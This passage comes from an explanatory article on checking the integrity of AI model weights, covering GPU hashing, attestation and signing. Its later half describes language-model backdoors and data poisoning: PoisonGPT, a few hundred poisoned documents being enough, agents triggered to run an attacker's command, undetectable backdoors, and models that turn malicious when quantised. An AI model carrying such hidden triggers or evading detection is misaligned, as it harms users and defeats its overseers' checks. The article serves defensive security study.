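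These results show that a GPU can hash a small language model in well under a second, but Gan and Ghodsi did not test a model close to 140 GB. They also ran the feature for sending data straight to the GPU in a compatibility mode that still passed the data through main memory, so they did not measure the full benefit of avoiding the main processor.

Sentry checks the weights only after the loader has parsed the file and placed the tensors in GPU memory, so a server still has to use safetensors or verify the file before loading it to guard against a malicious pickle file.

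Sentry's hash covers the tensors but not the model's configuration or tokenizer. It also differs from the ordinary file hashes in an OMS manifest, so a publisher who has signed a model with OMS would have to sign Sentry's hash as well.

Sentry can also check training data, but in a worse order. It adds each batch to a running hash and then lets the model train on that batch. It can verify the signature only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on all the data. A developer who sees this misordered check fail can still discard the trained model.

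### A second GPU design

Spoczynski and Melara published a similar design in October 2025. Their code is for Intel GPUs, and they hope to adapt it for other makers' hardware. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the software hashes it one piece at a time. After fine-tuning, it can reuse the hashes of unchanged parts.

Spoczynski and Melara say their method cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They describe the gain only in general terms, so Sentry's measurements are better evidence that GPU hashing is fast. The claim is plausible, since Sentry achieved a similar improvement on smaller models.

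The design is meant to close the check-to-use gap between the main processor and the GPU, but its example code for PyTorch leaves another gap. The code reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then has PyTorch read the file again from disk and load it into main memory. As with Boot Guard, the bytes loaded could differ from the bytes hashed.

The example also marks the model as verified as soon as it has computed a hash, and checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. Without keys, it does not compare the hash with anything, so the check is skipped. The published code is abbreviated and the full software may be stricter, but a developer who copied the example would get less protection than the design is meant to provide.

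### Where verified weights can still change

Kliukovkin's proposed check would run once, before the model server starts. The verified files then stay on a volume until the server reads them. KServe prevents the server from changing the files, but another program in the same deployment, or an administrator who can run commands there, might be able to change them. Kliukovkin assumes these programs and people are trustworthy, and calls the remaining risk a check-to-use gap.

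Hashing the weights during the download makes the gap between the check and the server's later read slightly longer than a separate pass would, because it checks the bytes as they arrive rather than the bytes on the disk. A separate pass would also catch a mistake in saving the file, but it would not close the gap, because the server still reads the file again later.

The gap between checking the weights and loading them can grow after a restart. Suppose the downloader verifies a model on Monday and the server crashes on Friday. Kubernetes can restart the server without running the downloader again, so the server loads Monday's files without a new check. An operator who sees the server start normally may not realise that the weights were last verified four days earlier.

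Caches can extend the gap. Spolti reports that KServe 0.18 lets each team keep its own store of downloaded models on the cluster. This saves time, but a model may stay in the store much longer than a single deployment would keep it. Kliukovkin advises that any record of a successful check should refer to the model's digest rather than its location, because the files at a location can change. Even then, the record applies only to the files as they were when checked, so the cluster must either prevent later changes or hash the files again.

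Weights can also change after they reach the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara warn that an attacker with access to GPU memory, or to the connection between the GPU and the main processor, could alter the model after verification. Sentry does not address this, because Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering before the weights enter GPU memory. Other researchers have shown that deliberately causing memory faults can change the numbers stored in a running model, so an attacker does not always need write permission.

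| Where the weights are | What could change them after the check | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A shared volume | Another program or an administrator | Storage that nobody can change |
| A volume or cache used after a restart | The same, over a longer time | A new check at every start |
| The path from main memory to the GPU | Someone with access to the connection | Hashing on the GPU |
| GPU memory | Someone with access to the memory, or a memory fault | Protected memory and repeated checks |

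Fast hashing makes repeated checks more practical. One of Spoczynski and Melara's examples verifies a running model every 30 seconds. This would limit how long a lasting change could go unnoticed, but the altered model could still answer many users between checks.

### Hardware that reports what it has loaded

An operator who controls the whole cluster can switch off any check in its software. Hardware attestation lets someone outside the cluster find out what software it is running. It uses a processor that can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Intel sells processors with this feature, and NVIDIA has added similar protection to its recent GPUs.

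Attestation can protect secret weights as follows:

1. The owner of the weights encrypts them and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. A protected environment starts on the operator's computer, and the processor records hashes of the software in it.
3. The processor signs a report that contains these hashes.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
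5. If they match, the key server sends the key, and the software decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

If someone has changed the software, the hashes do not match and the weights stay encrypted. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by a company that sells such services, contrasts this with the usual method on Kubernetes, where a program presents an identity from the cluster and the key server has to trust the cluster's management software. With attestation, the key server can rely on the processor's report instead.

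Secure boot on an iPhone blocks altered software from running, whereas a processor that supports attestation may run the software and report the change to a key server, which then withholds the key. The report is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. In the Boot Guard attack, for example, the laptop's security chip recorded nothing unusual.

### Does the report cover the weights?

The processor's report normally covers the software that starts in the protected environment. The weights arrive later as data, so the report does not cover them unless that software hashes them and adds the hash to the report. Without this step, the key server can confirm that an approved loader is running but not which model it has loaded.

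KServe's downloader can decrypt an encrypted model inside a protected environment, which keeps the weights secret from the rest of the computer. Kliukovkin calls integrity checking the "missing counterpart" of this feature. Many encryption methods do detect changes to an encrypted file, which gives some indirect protection. But encryption does not prevent a replay attack, in which an attacker substitutes an older version of the model, because a version encrypted with the same key would still decrypt correctly.

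If KServe adopts the proposal, it will also have to decide whether publishers should sign the encrypted file or the weights inside it. Signing the encrypted file lets the downloader reject a forged model before decrypting it, while a signature on the weights remains valid if someone encrypts them again with a new key.

Some researchers have designed systems that would include the weights. Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to confirm both the model's hash and the software that computed it, but they list this as a future feature that depends on new Intel technology for connecting protected environments to GPUs. Their current software can hash weights on a GPU but cannot prove to an outsider that it did so correctly. It is unclear how many commercial services already include a hash of the weights in their reports.

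### What could play the boot ROM's part?

Nothing in an ordinary AI server checks weights with permanent code and a built-in key, as an iPhone's Boot ROM checks the bootloader.

KServe's downloader is a sensible place for a check because it handles every byte of the models it fetches, but it is ordinary software that an administrator can replace. Kliukovkin's proposal also requires trust in the request, the cluster's rules, Kubernetes, the computer and the other programs in the deployment, which is far more than a boot ROM requires.

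A check on the GPU would leave a smaller gap because the GPU is closer to where the weights are used. In principle, a GPU maker could build a permanent check into the chip to block unverified weights from running. The check would need a rule about whose signatures to accept. If the maker chose the signers, it would have power over which models its customers could run, much as Microsoft has over boot software for PCs. If each owner chose them, the check would protect the owner from attackers but would not stop the owner from running an altered model.

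Both designs would also have to handle frequent changes to the weights. A phone maker can build in one key because it controls all the phone's boot software, but a single AI server may run models from several publishers, along with its owner's fine-tuned and quantised copies. The server therefore needs an updatable list of each model's key or digest, and it has to protect that list as carefully as the weights.

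*Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes a "verifiable root of trust" for AI models that combines attestation with rules about what may run. The paper presents this as future work, so it does not yet fill the gap.

A chain that starts with hardware attestation seems the most promising option. The processor would measure the loader, the loader would verify the weights, and the attestation report would include both results. For secret weights, the owner could enforce this by withholding the decryption key from any server with the wrong loader.

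This would not work for weights that anyone can download, because the operator does not need a key. Users of the service could instead ask for the report and refuse to send their data unless it matched the model they expected. Their software would have to check the report, since few people would compare hashes by hand.

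## Correctly signed weights that misbehave

A server can check every byte of a model, from the publisher's signature to the copy in GPU memory, and still run a harmful model, because the checks only confirm that the weights are the ones the publisher signed. They will pass even if someone corrupted the model before the publisher signed it.

### An altered copy and a corrupted original

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" (Huynh and Hardouin, *PoisonGPT*). The model still answered other questions normally. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

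The stunt did little harm. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the model was downloaded just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Mithril's chief executive believed the people who downloaded it knew about the change. Mithril was also developing a product for tracing where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

Signatures work well against this kind of attack. Google points out that an altered copy will either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. But EleutherAI would have to sign its models, and users would have to insist on EleutherAI's signature.

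Signatures do not help if EleutherAI's model is already corrupt when EleutherAI signs it. The publisher may be dishonest or unaware of the problem.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post. Data poisoning means planting text that will teach a model something harmful. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

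In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

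With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was tiny:

- 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens (short pieces of text) each make 420,000 tokens.
- The model trained on about 260 billion tokens.
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion is about 0.00016%.

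People sometimes overstate this result. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) applies it to "models of any size", but the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. The harm they tested, gibberish, was also fairly mild. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

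In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test post-training, with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program. The poison made up 0.1% of the original training text, and all the post-training data was clean.

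The backdoor survived. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. Counting any success in 32 attempts favours the attacker, but a popular agent would receive the trigger many times. With an unusual trigger that the attacker had to plant, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

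At a share of 0.1%, this attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. It still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, so a small amount of poison may be enough for a weak backdoor but not a reliable one.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. A reputable company could train such a model in good faith, test it, sign it and publish it, and everyone who downloaded it would see a valid signature.

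### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer has more options than someone who can only post text on the web. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as a slightly different loan amount, and then sell applicants the change they need.

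Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors of this kind are undetectable, meaning that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honest one. The proofs rely on standard assumptions in cryptography about which problems are too hard to solve. There are two main results:

- **Testing from outside:** The trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) by building in a digital signature check. The backdoor opens only for inputs that carry a valid signature. Without the private key, a tester cannot find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.
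- **Inspecting the weights:** For certain simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training needs.

The same mathematics that protects a model file from tampering can therefore hide a backdoor inside the model.

The second result matters more for published weights, but it covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and language models have dozens of layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to deeper networks. The backdoor lets the trainer make the model treat two very different inputs as almost the same. No test can reliably detect it from the weights, however much computing power the test uses.

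The deeper networks must still meet several conditions. For example, the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not exaggerate or shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models are not built this way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier method that does cover some language models, but call it far from practical. The proofs therefore rule out a test that works for every possible model, but they do not show that backdoors in today's language models are impossible to find.

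Poisoned data gives an attacker less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model its trigger only through labelled examples. Any examples that can teach the model the trigger can also teach a defender's program to recognise it. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore work out the trigger rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

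However, Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger, and will usually have them only after an attack or a successful search. The proof is about reconstructing a known backdoor, and doesn't help someone who has just downloaded a model find out whether it has one.

### What detection tools can find

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this situation that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner relies partly on memorisation. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind it, reports that backdoored models can often be made to repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tries likely trigger phrases and looks for unusual patterns in how the model responds.

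*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. All the backdoors in this test produced a fixed response. The scanner was less reliable with backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show how often the scanner raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still get all 13 right about one time in 18. On a hub with 2.1 million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 21,000 false alarms. Microsoft says the scanner is not a "silver bullet" and advises using it alongside other defences.

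Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights without running the model. This is good evidence against the common claim that nobody can learn anything about a backdoor from the weights alone. But the models had only a few hundred million parameters, and an attacker who knew the detection rule could train a model to defeat it.

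*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that came close to the trigger of a well-known test backdoor without finding it. Its top suggestions were about deployment, the right subject, but none of them set off the backdoor. A person reading the suggestions might become suspicious, but an automatic check that flagged only bad behaviour would pass the model.

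The hardest triggers to find may be situations rather than phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple examples but failed with more realistic ones, even though they already knew what the backdoor did. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models so that others can test their tools and compare methods more easily.

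An operator may not need to find the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites experiments in which a simple monitor of a model's internal activity detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. Those models were built for research, so a real attacker's model might be harder to detect.

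### Sabotaged checkpoints

Someone inside a company can corrupt a model partway through training. In October 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had fired an intern for interfering with its model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), an unusually large claim against an intern, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because of a dispute over resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company said the tampering affected a research project but not its official products. The PyTorch developer who cited this case described malicious code in checkpoints. On the OpenSSF podcast, Mihai Maruseac described interns who altered a checkpoint so that other interns' training would restart from it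 and produce a less accurate model. Maruseac did not name the company, so this may or may not be the same case.

Long training runs save checkpoints regularly so they can restart after a crash. To protect them, the training software could do the following:

1. It signs each checkpoint as it saves it, along with the number of training steps completed.
2. Before restarting, it verifies the signature without opening the checkpoint.
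3. It confirms that the number of steps matches the latest checkpoint it saved.

This would stop a colleague who can write to the shared storage but cannot use the signing key. The third step prevents a rollback to an older checkpoint, which could waste weeks of work.

Signing would not stop an employee with access to the training code or data from corrupting a model, because the software would sign the corrupted checkpoint as usual. A company therefore also has to restrict who can change the code, and keep the signing key away from the people who run the training.

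### Why a quantised copy needs its own signature

Many people run a quantised copy of a model because it needs less memory. The simplest form of quantisation divides each weight by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 0.1, four weights might change like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored as | Weight when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4237 | 4.237 | 4 | 0.4 |
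| −0.1861 | −1.861 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6502 | 6.502 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.0518 | 0.518 | 1 | 0.1 |

The original weights take 8 bytes at 16 bits each. The whole numbers need only 4 bits each, or 2 bytes, plus a little space to record the step. The new file therefore has a different hash, so the publisher's signature does not match it.

Nobody can reverse the rounding to check the copy against the original, because different weights can round to the same value. For example, 0.4237 and 0.3912 are both stored as 4. To rely on the publisher's signature, a user can download the original, verify it and quantise it themselves. If the quantising software always gives the same output for the same input, a user could also repeat someone else's quantisation and compare the hashes. Both options require downloading the large original, which many people choose a quantised copy to avoid.

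### Models that change when quantised

Quantising a verified original at home can still produce an unsafe model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reports that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but maliciously once a user quantises it. In one example, the quantised model inserted advertising for one brand. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes the same danger with several common quantisation methods.

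A hub that tested only the full-precision model would find nothing wrong with it. The user would have a genuine signature, an unaltered file and trustworthy quantising software, but would still end up with a harmful model.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a study in which models reduced to 4 bits remained largely trustworthy. The danger in quantisation comes from models that someone has deliberately prepared. The paper's own experiments involve an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model's behaviour. A malicious adapter could make a quantised model misbehave without changing the model itself. The signature on the main weights would remain valid, so an operator also has to check who made the adapter.

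Sharif proposes a signed record for each quantised model. It would give the hashes of the original model, the quantised copy and the quantising software, and list how much rounding had changed each layer. Users could reject a copy whose errors were unusually large. This check could reveal that someone had altered the weights during quantisation, but it probably wouldn't detect a model prepared in advance to misbehave, because its rounding errors could look normal. Sharif submitted the draft to an internet standards body as an individual, and it expired in October 2026.

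The practical answer is to test the exact version that will run. A good result for the full-precision model is only weak evidence that its quantised copies will behave well, just as a test of one version of a program is weak evidence about the next.

### Is signed firmware any safer?

Signed firmware can also be harmful. A signed tool from DT Research could disable Secure Boot's checks, and a dishonest maker could sign a deliberate backdoor.

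Firmware is easier to examine than model weights, however. Each instruction has a defined effect, and engineers can compare a program's behaviour with its specification. Daniel Golle could see that U-Boot's signature check left out a root hash, and could add it. Nobody can look at one weight in a language model and say what its value should be, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together.

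This difference is one of degree. Makers often publish firmware without its source code. Google compares inspecting a model to reverse-engineering a finished program to look for malware, which is also slow and unreliable. A serious mistake can go unnoticed even in public source code, as one did in U-Boot's for almost 13 years.

Repairs are harder to confirm in a model than in a faulty signature check, where a programmer can explain the change and test it. A developer who tries to train a backdoor out of a model may not know whether it is gone. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier research by Anthropic, though *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised method that did better.

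Weights are easier to contain than firmware. Firmware controls the machine directly, but a model only produces output, and other software decides what to do with it. An operator who doesn't fully trust a model can keep it away from private files and stop it from running commands. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested would then do much less damage. These restrictions don't protect against false answers like those from PoisonGPT.

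### Accountability, tracing and signed test results

Supporters of signing do not claim that it makes a model safe. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It argues that signatures are still useful because people can sign other claims about a model, and anyone who signs a false claim can lose users' trust.

| Signed claim | What it can help with | What it leaves open |
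|---|---|---|
| "I released these files" | Detecting an altered copy | Whether the original was already corrupt |
| "I trained the model on this data" | Finding other models trained on the same data | Whether the data contains poison |
| "The model scored 90% on this test" | Holding the tester to the result | How the model behaves outside the test |

Accountability works best against a publisher with a reputation to lose, because an attacker who signs under a new name has little at stake. A signature can also point to the wrong culprit, since a company that didn't know its model's training data was poisoned would have signed it in good faith. CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could be used against a producer, because it proves that the producer released the harmful model.

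Tracing affected models is the stronger argument for signing records of training data. If researchers discover 250 poisoned documents in a popular dataset, a company can use the signed records to find out quickly which of its models to withdraw or retrain. Maruseac describes a planned system that would do this automatically. Without such records, staff would have to search old notes and spreadsheets, and might miss a quantised or fine-tuned copy.

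These records are useful only after someone has found the problem, and they can be hard to verify. Huynh and Hardouin point out that repeating the training would often cost too much, and that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get identical weights. Even a completely accurate record could miss a backdoor. In the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer uses the agreed data and method, so the record would also have to prove that nobody had chosen the random numbers dishonestly.

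Signed test results stop a publisher from quietly changing a score or using one model's score to sell another. But poisoned models can get almost exactly the same scores as clean ones, so a signed benchmark result is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A signed result from a backdoor scanner would be better evidence, especially if an independent tester ran the scan on the quantised version that people actually use. The result should also name the scanner and give the date, because a model that passes today may fail when someone builds a better scanner.
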